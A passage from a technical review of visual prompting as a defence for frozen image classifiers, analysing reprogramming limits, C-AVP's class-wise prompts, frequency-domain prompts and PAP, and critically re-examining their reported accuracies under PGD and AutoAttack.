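Whenever this output is positive, $(q_+-q_-)^\top x$ is positive too, and whenever it is negative, so is $(q_+-q_-)^\top x$. With a pattern $v$ added, the network can therefore be right only where the linear classifier $(q_+-q_-)^\top(x+v)$ is right, and on a linear classifier the pattern is only a bias. If the new task requires the opposite direction, no bias will help. Englert and Lazić prove that the accuracy is then at most

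$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,e^{-2d\tau^2\cos^2\alpha},$$

where $\tau$ is the amount by which the flip probability falls short of one half and $\alpha$ is the angle between $\phi$ and $q_+-q_-$. Unless the task becomes too noisy as $d$ grows, this approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. Choosing the opposite label mapping in advance only changes which tasks fail.

The pattern has $d$ adjustable values in both theorems, but its best accuracy is close to 100% on one network and close to 50% on the other. Its capacity to reach high accuracy therefore depends on the frozen weights as well as on the pattern itself.

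Englert and Lazić confirmed in experiments that large random networks can also be reprogrammed, which Elsayed and colleagues had mostly failed to do. Englert and Lazić traced much of that failure to batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so these layers do nothing. After Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing 50 images of random noise through each network, one pattern per network classified handwritten digits with 88.8% to 91.8% accuracy on five architectures and 72.0% on ResNet-152V2. The digit made up 4.6% of the combined image and the pattern made up the rest.

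Such a faint image does not hinder an attacker who perturbs the digit before the system mixes it with the pattern. Mixing shrinks the perturbation to 4.6% of its size, but it shrinks the differences between digits by the same factor. Because the pattern dominates the input, it also largely determines which ReLUs are active, so the network responds to the digit almost linearly. The pattern in effect selects one of the many linear classifiers contained in the frozen weights, which may be why reprogramming works so well on simple images. For the reprogrammed classifier to be robust, one of those linear classifiers would have to be robust.

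In *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied the limits of a shared pattern on individual images. They used an ImageNet classifier to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, with the pattern covering either the whole image or a border of medium or narrow width. The medium border worked best for an image of a Sphynx cat, the full pattern for an Abyssinian and the narrow border for a Bengal. During training, the loss rose on many images while the average loss fell. When they retrained the network's weights instead, the loss fell on practically all images.

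Their remedy keeps one shared pattern but varies its strength from image to image:

$$x \;\mapsto\; r(x)+v\odot h(r(x)).$$

Here $r$ resizes the image and $h$ is a small convolutional network that computes a mask, with a separate value for each colour channel. The mask network adds less than 0.2% to the number of parameters. Since it can learn to give every image the same mask, this method can reproduce any classifier that a fixed mask can produce. Its lowest achievable error, with or without an attack, is therefore no higher than that of a fixed mask. The argument does not show how much lower the error will be, or whether training will find the best solution.

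Using a ResNet-18 on 11 datasets, Cai and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 46.85% with a shared pattern over the whole image, 52.53% with the shared pattern and image-specific masks combined, and 42.59% with the output of $h$ added directly, without a shared pattern. On house numbers, the shared pattern alone reached 78.3%, compared with 51.1% for the image-specific pattern alone. On 102 kinds of flowers, the shared pattern reached 23.2%, the image-specific pattern 32.2%, and the combination 38.7%. A single pattern thus seems to work best when the images have a common layout, which is similar to what Bahng and colleagues found for datasets whose images look alike.

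All these accuracies are for unattacked images. The mask network computes its mask from the image it receives, so an attacker who perturbs the image can also change the mask, which isn't possible with a constant prompt.

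## Can a separate prompt for each class do better?

Learning one prompt for each class is a compromise between using one prompt for all images and a new one for every image. All cat images share one prompt, for example, and all ship images share another. Images within a class have more in common than the dataset as a whole, so the changes they each favor in a shared prompt during training should conflict less. Chen and colleagues developed this idea into class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP).

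Their simplest version splits the training images by class. If $D_i$ contains the training images of class $i$ and $v_i$ is the prompt for that class, it solves

$$\min_{v_1,\dots,v_N\in\mathcal{C}}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_i}\big[L(\theta,x+v_i,i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_i}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x'+v_i,i)\Big]\Big\}.$$

This applies the universal prompt's objective to each of the $N$ classes separately. No term contains two different prompts, so the training of each prompt does not depend on the others.

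On CIFAR-10, with the same frozen ResNet18 as before, the ten prompts gave 19.69% standard accuracy and 13.91% robust accuracy against ten steps of PGD. The single universal prompt did better, with 27.75% and 16.9%, and had a tenth as many learned values. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to two problems. The class of a test image is unknown, so the system has to guess which prompt to use, and a prompt trained on only one class also pushes images of every other class towards that class.

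### Choosing a prompt when the class is unknown

Chen and colleagues' selection rule tries every prompt. Let $f_i(z)$ be the frozen network's score for class $i$ on input $z$. The system answers

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{i}\; f_i(x+v_i).$$

The method adds the cat prompt and records only the cat score, adds the dog prompt and records only the dog score, and so on. The highest recorded score determines both the prompt and the predicted class.

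Suppose there are three classes and the image shows a cat. The scores in this table are invented, and the recorded ones are in bold.

| Prompt added to the cat image | Cat score | Dog score | Ship score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat prompt | **7** | 3 | 1 |
| Dog prompt | 5 | **4** | 0 |
| Ship prompt | 4 | 1 | **2** |

The recorded scores are 7, 4 and 2, so the system correctly predicts "cat". The network would still score "cat" highest with the dog or ship prompt added, but the system doesn't use those cat scores to decide.

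Now replace the ship prompt with one that pushes every image towards "ship":

| Prompt added to the cat image | Cat score | Dog score | Ship score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat prompt | **7** | 3 | 1 |
| Dog prompt | 5 | **4** | 0 |
| Ship prompt | 2 | 1 | **9** |

The system answers "ship", because 9 is greater than 7. The cat prompt works as well as before, and the error comes entirely from the ship prompt, which doesn't belong on this image. Converting the scores in each row to probabilities doesn't help, because "ship" then gets 99.9% under the ship prompt and "cat" gets 98.0% under the cat prompt.

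Chen and colleagues compare such a prompt to the trigger in a backdoor attack, where someone tampers with a network's training so that a certain pattern, placed on any image, makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. Nobody tampered with this ResNet18, but the simple objective leads to similar patterns. The ship prompt is trained only on ships, so if it makes the network answer "ship" with near certainty on every input, both the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss on $D_{\text{ship}}$ are close to zero. The same pattern would work very badly as a universal prompt, because the network would be confidently wrong about the other nine classes.

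If all ten prompts worked as perfect triggers, all ten recorded scores would be high for every image. The predicted class would then depend on which trigger was strongest and hardly at all on the image. The simple version's standard accuracy is 19.69%, less than ten points above the 10% expected from guessing.

### What separate prompts add

The selection rule turns the frozen network into a new classifier with the scores

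$$g_i(x)=f_i(x+v_i).$$

A universal prompt is the same for every class, so the classifier computes all the class scores from one prompted image. Class-wise prompts give each class its own prompted image, so the system can compare the cat score from one image with the ship score from another.

On a linear classifier, separate prompts have no advantage over a single prompt if the weight vectors of the ten classes are linearly independent and the pixel range is wide enough. Each prompt again only changes a bias, and under these conditions a single prompt can produce the same ten biases.

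### Three losses that link the prompts

C-AVP keeps the simple objective and adds three losses that each involve the prompts of more than one class. These losses are easiest to follow using the tables above, which have a row for each prompt and a column for each class.

The selection loss compares the recorded scores with one another:

$$\ell_1=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max\Big\{\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x+v_k)-f_y(x+v_y),\,-\tau\Big\}.$$

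This loss term penalises the prompts when a wrong class scores higher with its own prompt than the correct class does with its own. This is exactly when the selection rule makes a mistake. The threshold $\tau$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, stops training from widening a margin that is already large enough.

The trigger loss compares two scores in the same row, and applies to images that do not belong to the prompt's class:

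$$\ell_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq i}\max\big\{f_i(x+v_i)-f_y(x+v_i),\,-\tau\big\}.$$

It penalises the ship prompt for making a cat image score higher as a ship than as a cat, so a ship prompt that makes the classifier label every image a ship no longer has a low loss.

The matching loss compares scores in the column of the correct class:

$$\ell_3=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max\Big\{\max_{k\neq y}f_y(x+v_k)-f_y(x+v_y),\,-\tau\Big\}.$$

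It penalises the prompts if a cat scores higher as a cat under the dog or ship prompt than under the cat prompt.

In the first table, all three losses are at their minimum of −0.1 for the cat image. In the second, the selection loss is $9-7=2$, and the ship prompt's contribution to the trigger loss is $9-2=7$. The matching loss stays at −0.1 because the cat score is still highest under the cat prompt. The ship score of 9 causes the error, but the matching loss doesn't include it.

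The trigger loss can also fail to penalize a mistake. Suppose the cat prompt gives a cat image a cat score of only 3, while the dog prompt gives it a cat score of 6 and a dog score of 5. The trigger loss does not penalize the dog prompt, because 5 is less than 6. But the system compares the dog prompt's dog score of 5 with the cat prompt's cat score of 3, and predicts "dog". Here the selection loss is 2 and the matching loss is 3, so either would correct the prompts.

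There is some redundancy among the three. If the trigger and matching losses are both at their minimum for an image, then for every wrong class $k$

$$f_k(x+v_k)\;\le\; f_y(x+v_k)-\tau\;\le\; f_y(x+v_y)-2\tau,$$

so the selection rule gives the correct answer and the selection loss is at its minimum too. Training rarely gets every image this far, however, and the selection loss acts directly on the comparison that decides the answer.

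The complete C-AVP objective is

$$\min_{v_1,\dots,v_N\in\mathcal{C}}\;\ell_0+\gamma\,(\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the simple objective and $\gamma=3$. The other settings match those of the universal prompt.

The three added losses use only unattacked images, and $\ell_0$ pairs each attacked image with the prompt for its true class. Training therefore never combines an attacked cat image with the dog prompt. At test time, though, an attacker can succeed either by lowering the cat score under the cat prompt or by raising the dog score under the dog prompt.

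### Results on CIFAR-10

C-AVP reached 57.57% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 34.75% against ten PGD steps, 34.62% against 20, 34.51% against 50 and 33.63% against 100. Both kinds of accuracy are far higher than with the simple version, although the two methods use the same selection rule and the same number and size of prompts. The simple version's lower accuracy was therefore not due to having too few learned values.

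The abstract by Chen and colleagues reports gains of 2.1 times in standard accuracy and 2 times in robust accuracy over "the conventional VP method". These ratios compare C-AVP with the adversarially trained universal prompt:

$$\frac{57.57}{27.75}\approx2.1,\qquad \frac{34.75}{16.9}\approx2.$$

The name is a little misleading, because training a conventional visual prompt involves no attacks. C-AVP reaches 34.75% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy is about 37 points lower than the bare network's.

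The two gains are also linked. C-AVP's robust accuracy doubled because the system classified about twice as many images correctly before any attack. Those images are no harder to attack than the ones the universal prompt gets right, since 60% are still classified correctly under the ten-step attack (34.75/57.57), compared with 61% for the universal prompt.

Retraining the weights still works much better. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 84.22% standard accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and 44.94% robust accuracy under the more demanding AutoAttack.

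The significance of C-AVP's reported 34.75% robust accuracy depends on what the attack targeted. Chen and colleagues define robust accuracy as accuracy on prompted adversarial examples "against the victim model", and they describe no attack on the selection rule. Ordinary PGD can attack that rule because the scores $g_i$ have gradients. Running more steps doesn't make the test reliable if the attack optimizes the wrong loss. In a later test by Xu and colleagues, C-AVP had only 0.01% robust accuracy against an attack that used the prompts.

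### Which of the losses matter

Chen and colleagues also trained the prompts with different combinations of the three losses. All values are percentages, and the attack is ten-step PGD. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of initially correct images that are still classified correctly under attack.

| Losses added to the simple objective | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy |
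|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.69 | 13.91 | 71 |
| Selection | 22.72 | 13.01 | 57 |
| Trigger | 40.01 | 25.40 | 63 |
| Matching | 17.44 | 11.78 | 68 |
| Selection and trigger | 57.03 | 32.39 | 57 |
| Selection and matching | 26.02 | 15.80 | 61 |
| All three | 57.57 | 34.75 | 60 |

The trigger loss makes the largest difference. It doubles standard accuracy on its own, and no combination without it exceeds 26.02%. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation that mismatched prompts cause most of the selection errors. The selection loss achieves little alone, but adding it to the trigger loss raises standard accuracy by another 17 points.

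One reason may be that the two losses correct different numbers of prompts at a time. For a given image, the selection loss involves only the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one, so it adjusts at most two prompts, while the trigger loss can adjust all nine mismatched prompts. If all nine are strong triggers, weakening one means that the next strongest gets the highest score instead.

On its own, the matching loss lowers standard accuracy by about two points. It can raise the cat score under the cat prompt and lower it under the others, but it doesn't limit the dog score under the dog prompt, which competes with the cat score under the cat prompt in the selection rule. When added to the other two losses, the matching loss raises standard accuracy by 0.54 points and robust accuracy by 2.36 points. Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each setting and no measure of variation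 between training runs, so the smaller of these differences could be due to chance. They did not report results for the trigger and matching losses without the selection loss, which would have tested how far the redundancy in the formulas holds in practice.

Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out the matching loss to reduce the computation needed for training. This would probably save little in an efficient implementation, because the trigger loss already requires running the network on each image with all nine mismatched prompts, and the matching loss needs no other inputs.

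Conditional robust accuracy stays between 57% and 71% in the table, while standard accuracy ranges from 17.44% to 57.57%. The added losses thus mainly improve the choice of prompt on unattacked images, which is all their formulas cover. When Chen and colleagues counted how often the rule selected each prompt for the test images of each class, they also found that C-AVP selected the correct prompt more often than the simple version. Many of its remaining errors were between similar classes, such as aeroplanes and ships.

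### Comparison with other test-time defences

Chen and colleagues also compared C-AVP with three defences that leave the original weights alone but do extra work on each test image:

- Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision*, adjust the image before classifying it. They take small gradient steps that make the network's outputs agree on two differently cropped or flipped copies of the image.
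- Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) add random noise to the image and remove it with a separate denoising network. They do this ten times and average the classifier's answers.
- Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, add corrections to the activations inside the network. For each image, they optimise the corrections to bring the activations closer to the patterns that normal training images produce.

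The table gives Chen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Inference time is relative to a network without the defence, and the attack is ten steps of PGD.

| Defence | Inference time | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the image | 518× | 85.9% | 0.4% |
| Adding and removing noise | 176× | 91.1% | 40.3% |
| Correcting the activations | 59× | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| C-AVP | 1.4× | 57.6% | 34.8% |

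C-AVP is by far the fastest of these defences, but each of the others beats it on standard accuracy, robust accuracy or both. The denoising defence is 33.5 points higher on standard accuracy and 5.5 points higher on robust accuracy. The defence that corrects activations has similar standard accuracy to C-AVP, and its robust accuracy is almost 16 points higher. The defence that adjusts the image is the only one less robust than C-AVP, but its standard accuracy is 28 points higher.

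Some of these accuracies differ greatly from what the defences' own designers measured. Shi, Holtz and Mishne reported 84.07% standard accuracy and 51.42% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They trained the network jointly with the loss that their defence uses at test time, whereas Chen and colleagues applied every defence to a ResNet18 with ordinary training, which may explain the drop to 0.4%. For the defence that corrects activations, the designers reported lower robust accuracy than Chen and colleagues did. Chen, Li and Zhang measured standard accuracy of 88% to 89% on a ResNet-20, but robust accuracy of at most 11% against PGD at 8/255. They reached 50% only at a budget of 2/255.

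Stronger attacks lower the figures again. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for each of nine such defences. The image-adjusting defence retained 3.7% robust accuracy and the denoising defence 33.7%, both at 8/255. The defence that corrects activations retained 5.6% at 2/255. C-AVP was not among the nine, and its 34.75% was measured under a standard attack rather than one designed to break it, so the evidence doesn't reliably rank these defences by robustness.

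### What the extra prompts cost

The third ratio in the abstract is a 42-fold speed-up over earlier test-time defences. It comes from dividing the inference time of the fastest rival by that of C-AVP:

$$\frac{59}{1.4}\approx42.$$

The other two rivals would give ratios of 126 and 370, so Chen and colleagues chose the comparison least favourable to their own method. But the figures for the three rivals match those of Croce and colleagues, who measured each defence relative to its own undefended network: a small ResNet-18, a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-20. Croce and colleagues warn that such measurements also depend on the hardware and on how well the code is optimised. The ratio of 42 therefore does not compare the running times of two defences on the same network.

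The 1.4 figure needs explaining. C-AVP does no optimisation at test time, and adding a border to an image takes almost no computation. But the selection rule needs a score from every prompt, so a system with $N$ classes has to run the frozen network on $N$ prompted versions of each image. On CIFAR-10 that means ten forward passes instead of one, or about ten times the arithmetic. If the prompted images aren't clipped, the ten versions could share the first convolution, since $W(x+v_i)=Wx+Wv_i$ and the system can compute each $Wv_i$ in advance, but every layer after the first ReLU still has to run ten times.

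Ten times the arithmetic doesn't always take ten times as long, because a single 32×32 image occupies only a small part of a modern graphics processor, which may process a batch of ten in little more time than one. An increase of 1.4 times is therefore plausible for someone who classifies one image at a time and sends all ten versions through together. But if a service already fills its processor with different images, each image would take up ten places in the batch, and the service could handle only about a tenth as many images per second, so an increase of only 1.4 times is implausible. Chen and colleagues do not say which situation they measured.

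Counting passes through the network gives a different picture of the comparison.

| Defence | Network passes for each CIFAR-10 image | Measured inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the image | 111 forward, 110 backward | 518× |
| Adding and removing noise | 10 through the classifier, 200 through the denoising network | 176× |
| Correcting the activations | 5 forward, 4 backward | 59× |
| C-AVP | 10 forward | 1.4× |

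The pass counts for the three rivals follow from Croce and colleagues' descriptions. The defence that corrects activations needs about as many passes as C-AVP, so most of the 42-fold difference in speed must come from the other calculations it performs at each layer, from running its passes one after another, or from the implementation. If C-AVP took ten times as long as the bare network, it would be 5.9 times as fast as that defence instead of 42 times, but still about 18 times as fast as the denoising defence and 52 times as fast as the one that adjusts the image.

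CIFAR-10 also favours C-AVP because it has only ten classes. C-AVP needs one pass per class for each image, which means 100 passes for 100 classes and 1,000 for ImageNet, while the compute its rivals need does not grow this way. Even with parallel processing, hardware cannot keep running a thousand passes in the time of one. Xu and colleagues raise this objection to C-AVP and avoid it in their own defence by first running the network without a prompt, then applying only the prompts for the class it predicts.

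Storage also grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the ten borders contain 23,040 values, which is negligible next to the weights of a ResNet18. For ImageNet, a thousand borders of width 30 on 224×224 images would contain about 70 million values, more than twice the number of weights in a ResNet-50. Training would become harder too, because the trigger loss would compare every image with the prompts of the 999 classes it does not belong to.

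## Do frequency-domain prompts, or prompts matched to the image, do better?

C-AVP adds its prompts to pixel values and has to try every class's prompt on each image. Two later defences instead write the prompt into the image's frequencies and pick it with a quicker rule.

### What frequencies describe in an image

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing and direction. Broad stripes are low frequencies and fine stripes are high ones. For every wave $k$ the transform gives one complex number,

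$$F_k = A_k\,e^{i\varphi_k}.$$

The amplitude $A_k$ is the strength of the wave, and the phase $\varphi_k$ determines where its light stripes fall. The inverse transform adds all the waves back together and returns the original image exactly. Sliding the image sideways, so that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other, changes the phases but not the amplitudes.

Low frequencies carry most of an image's energy and its broad content, while high frequencies carry edges and texture (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Training Spatial-Frequency Visual Prompts and Probabilistic Clusters for Accurate Black-Box Transfer Learning*). Xu and colleagues instead associate phase with the structure of objects and amplitude with their texture.

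Attacks tend to use higher frequencies. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that low-frequency perturbations of CLIP's input needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency perturbations did at 2/255. Phase also matters more than amplitude. Xu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images until an ordinary classifier got none of them right. Restoring the images' original phases raised accuracy to 47.81%, while restoring their original amplitudes raised it to only 13.41%.

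### Cluster prompts in the medium and high frequencies

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, worked with masked autoencoders (MAE). These are vision transformers that first learn to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden photographs, and then learn labels in the ordinary way. On ImageNet, 20 steps of PGD at only 1/255 cut the accuracy of an MAE from 83.6% to 1.9%. The same architecture trained on labels alone kept 8.8%. The MAE also lost more accuracy than the other networks when Huang and colleagues removed the finer waves from unattacked images. They concluded that predicting raw pixels makes a network depend on fine detail, and they set out to fill those frequencies with learned patterns:

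1. Pass the training images through the pretrained encoder $E$ and sort the resulting features into 1,000 clusters. The centre $c_i$ of each cluster is its prototype.
2. Give each cluster $i$ a prompt $p_i$ and add it to the Fourier transform $\mathcal F(x)$ of the images in that cluster. A mask $m$ removes the prompt's low frequencies, within a radius of one-eighth of the image size:
$$x_p=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(x)+m\odot p_i\big).$$
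3. Train each prompt to lower the cross-entropy loss on the prompted images.
4. For a test image, find the prototype nearest to $E(x)$ and apply the prompt of that cluster.
5. Run the classifier on the plain image and on the prompted one, add the two sets of scores (the logits), and answer with the highest total.

Huang and colleagues mention no attacked images in step 3, and their loss is the ordinary one on clean prompted images. They contrast their method with C-AVP, whose prompts they describe as learned on adversarial examples. The frequency prompts therefore appear to be ordinary visual prompts confined to part of the spectrum, and any robustness is a by-product of training for accuracy. Chen and colleagues' ordinary prompt had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, though the attack budget was eight times as large.

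The table shows the main result and the variants that Huang and colleagues tested, in per cent, with attacks at 1/255. Each variant changes one part of the default system unless noted otherwise.

| System | Standard accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE without a prompt | 83.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Default: 1,000 cluster prompts, medium and high frequencies | 82.7 | 69.3 | 15.9 |
| One universal prompt | 78.3 | 35.2 | 3.8 |
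| 500 clusters | 81.3 | 68.6 | 12.2 |
| 1,500 clusters | 82.3 | 62.4 | 9.2 |
| Prompts in the low and medium frequencies | 83.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Prompts in all frequencies | 80.5 | 26.6 | 3.2 |
| Prompts learned as pixels over the whole image | 78.3 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| Default without the plain image's logits | 80.5 | 70.3 | 16.1 |

The default system loses less than one point of standard accuracy, far less than C-AVP, which reached only 50.2% on the same MAE. But its robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 15.9%, less than a quarter of its accuracy under PGD, even with an attack budget one-eighth of the usual size for CIFAR-10. The prompts also helped networks that weren't pretrained as masked autoencoders. For example, the accuracy of the transformer trained on labels alone rose from 8.8% to 45.0% under PGD and from 0.1% to 11.9% under AutoAttack.

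One of the comparisons on smaller datasets casts doubt on the PGD figures. On DTD, a texture dataset, Huang and colleagues report 46.0% standard accuracy for C-AVP but 55.1% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. An attacker who can see the whole system can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack aimed at that system should not raise its accuracy.

### The same pattern in other coordinates

A frequency-domain prompt looks like a new kind of object, but the Fourier transform is linear, so

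$$\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(x)+m\odot p\big)=x+\mathcal F^{-1}(m\odot p).$$

The right-hand side is an image plus a fixed pattern of pixels, so each of Huang and colleagues' prompts is an additive pixel prompt without low frequencies. The earlier points about additive prompts all apply to it.

If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the network receives $x+\delta+\mathcal F^{-1}(m\odot p)$. This sum contains all of $\delta$, at every frequency, so the attacker has as much room to perturb the image as before unless clipping removes part of $\delta$. If the prompt helps, it must do so by changing how the network responds. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the prompts occupying the medium and high frequencies and so leaving an attacker less room. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), a survey, describes the method in the same terms.

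A prompt over all pixels and a prompt over all frequencies can produce exactly the same patterns, so the rise from 10.5% with pixels to 26.6% with frequencies under PGD must come from training. Plain gradient descent would follow the same path in both cases, apart from the step size. But Huang and colleagues used AdamW, which scales the step separately for each learned value, and those values change when the pattern is written as waves. Under AutoAttack the difference is small, at 0.9% against 3.2%.

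The mask's effect is also puzzling. It removes a disc covering only about 5% of the frequencies ($\pi/8^2\approx0.05$), yet PGD accuracy is 69.3% with the mask and 26.6% without it. A prompt over all frequencies could reproduce any masked prompt by setting the 5% that the mask removes to zero, so if training had optimized robustness perfectly, the unmasked prompt would have done at least as well. But training on clean images doesn't favor robust prompts, and the mask seems to steer it away from some of the fragile ones.

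Using 1,000 prompts instead of one raises PGD accuracy from 35.2% to 69.3% and standard accuracy by 4.4 points. Some of this gain could come from label information in the choice of cluster. If most images in a cluster show goldfinches, its prompt can become a trigger for "goldfinch", and an attacker then has to overcome the trigger or move the image to another cluster. Huang and colleagues do not report how closely their 1,000 clusters match ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the size of this effect is unknown. Ordinary PGD can change the cluster only by accident, because choosing the nearest prototype has no useful gradient. When a differentiable selector replaced this choice, PGD accuracy fell to 53.8%.

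### One phase prompt and one amplitude prompt per class

Xu and colleagues' defence, phase and amplitude-aware prompting (PAP), returns to one set of prompts per class. It changes the two parts of the transform separately. For an image with phases $\varphi_x$ and amplitudes $A_x$, and class $i$, the prompted image is

$$x^p=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\varphi_x+p_{\varphi,i},\;A_x+w\,p_{A,i}\big),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the amplitude prompt. Each prompt starts as the phases or amplitudes of a random training image from its class.

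The phase prompt is a real departure from a pixel prompt. Adding $p_k$ to the phase of wave $k$ multiplies the whole coefficient by a constant:

$$A_k\,e^{i(\varphi_k+p_k)}=e^{ip_k}F_k .$$

Multiplying each coefficient by a constant is a linear filter, which we can write as a matrix $K$ acting on the image. In a linear classifier with weights $u$, the score becomes

$$u^\top Kx=(K^\top u)^\top x .$$

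The phase prompt therefore changes the effective weights, and the attacker's gain becomes $\varepsilon\|K^\top u\|_1$. With an additive prompt, the gain stays at $\varepsilon\|u\|_1$.

The filter leaves every amplitude unchanged, so it can move a wave but cannot delete it. It would achieve nothing in the earlier linear example with 101 equal weights, because equal weights contain only the zero-frequency component, which is constant, so moving it changes nothing.

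Training combines four losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+3\,\mathcal L_{\text{nat}}+400\,\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}+4\,\mathcal L_{\text{mis}} .$$

The first two are the cross-entropy on attacked and on clean images, with each image given the prompt for its true class. Xu and colleagues trained on attacked images, but they seem to have computed the attacks on the network without prompts, because they reserved attacks computed with the prompts in place for a separate test, in which they retrained the prompts on those attacks. If so, their default training does not solve the min-max problem of adversarial training.

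The reconstruction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$ averages $e^{|\tilde m^p-m|}$ over the pixels, where $\tilde m^p$ is a pixel of the prompted attacked image and $m$ is the same pixel of the clean original. The loss has a weight of 400, so an average difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds about 4 to the total loss. By comparison, a uniform guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The reconstruction loss keeps the prompted images recognisable. Removing it lowered standard accuracy from 87.12% to 83.64%, but average accuracy over three attacks stayed at about 61%.

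The mismatch loss resembles C-AVP's trigger loss but uses attacked images instead of clean ones. For each attacked image $\tilde x$ of class $y$, training picks a random wrong class $j$, applies the prompts of that class, and computes

$$\max\big\{f_j(\tilde x^{p_j})-f_y(\tilde x^{p_j}),\,-0.1\big\}.$$

Every five epochs, Xu and colleagues also adjust the strength of the amplitude prompts:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w\times\frac{\text{accuracy on attacked images with amplitude prompts only}}{\text{accuracy on attacked images with phase prompts only}} .$$

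Under this rule, $w$ can settle only where the two accuracies are equal or at zero, as it did on the ordinary ResNet18. In a preliminary test with fixed weights, prompts dominated by amplitude had 5.64% accuracy under PGD, while prompts dominated by phase had 34.44%. At that ratio, the 20 updates in a training run would shrink $w$ by a factor of more than $10^{15}$. The finished defence on this network is therefore a phase filter for each class, and the amplitude prompts have no effect.

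At test time, choosing the prompts by predicted label takes two passes through the network, however many classes there are.

### Results, and who picks the prompt

The table shows Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ResNet18, in per cent, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Prompts | How the system picks one | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.83 | 0.00 |
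| PAP, universal | One for all images | 87.54 | 31.81 |
| PAP, class-wise | Predicted label | 87.12 | 37.34 |
| PAP, class-wise | C-AVP's rule | 86.59 | 38.33 |
| C-AVP | Predicted label | 92.67 | 0.61 |
| C-AVP | Its own rule | 52.17 | 32.26 |

In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, PAP scores 37.34% and C-AVP scores 0.61%. But they ran C-AVP with a selection rule that Chen and colleagues had not designed it for. When both defences use C-AVP's own rule, the gap shrinks to about six points, 38.33% against 32.26%. PAP has a clearer advantage in standard accuracy, where it leads by 34 points.

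The gains are much smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With a WideResNet-28-10, PAP lowered standard accuracy from 66.62% to 57.30% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 5.33%. PAP did far better against C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, reaching 80.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.14% on Tiny-ImageNet. C&W leaves an image just across the decision boundary of the network it was aimed at, so a slight change to the image can move it back across.

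The universal version already accounts for most of PAP's robustness on CIFAR-10. Having a prompt for each class adds 5.5 points under AutoAttack and costs 0.4 points of standard accuracy. It would be natural to credit those 5.5 points to a better match between prompt and image, but the first row of the table rules this out. Xu and colleagues consider attackers who know the prompts separately, so AutoAttack presumably targeted the bare network here, and it left that network with 0.00% accuracy. The predicted label was then wrong for every attacked image, and so was the prompt. If $q$ is the share of attacked images that receive the prompt of their true class, robust accuracy is

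$$q\,r_{\text{match}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{mismatch}},$$

where $r_{\text{match}}$ and $r_{\text{mismatch}}$ are the accuracies with the right and the wrong prompts. With $q=0$, the whole 37.34% comes from mismatched prompts.

The mismatch loss may explain why prompts for the wrong class still work. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the system applies the dog prompt, which was trained to keep the dog score below the true class's score on attacked images of other classes. The wrong label is therefore useful because it identifies which answer to guard against, and a universal prompt cannot use that information.

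Removing the mismatch loss reduced standard accuracy to 10.01% and average robust accuracy to 10.43%, no better than guessing. That is more damage than the argument predicts. Without the loss, each prompt might become a trigger for its own class. But since the prompt is chosen using the predicted label, the trigger would only repeat that label, and accuracy would be about 95% on clean images and zero under attack. Chance-level accuracy on clean images suggests that training failed in some other way, which Xu and colleagues do not explain.

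The prompts that Xu and colleagues trained on the ResNet18 also work on other networks. They gave a WideResNet-28-10 41.81% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than they gave the ResNet18, and a VGG19 34.28%. A Swin Transformer reached only 10.13%. With C-AVP's prompts, the WideResNet did no better than chance even without an attack. PAP's filters thus seem to disturb perturbations in a way that helps several convolutional networks, rather than depend on a robust region specific to one of them.

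### Why an attack can mislead the selector

The nearest-prototype rule is also open to attack. Expanding the squared distance shows that it picks the cluster with the highest value of

$$c_i^\top E(x)-\tfrac12\|c_i\|^2 .$$

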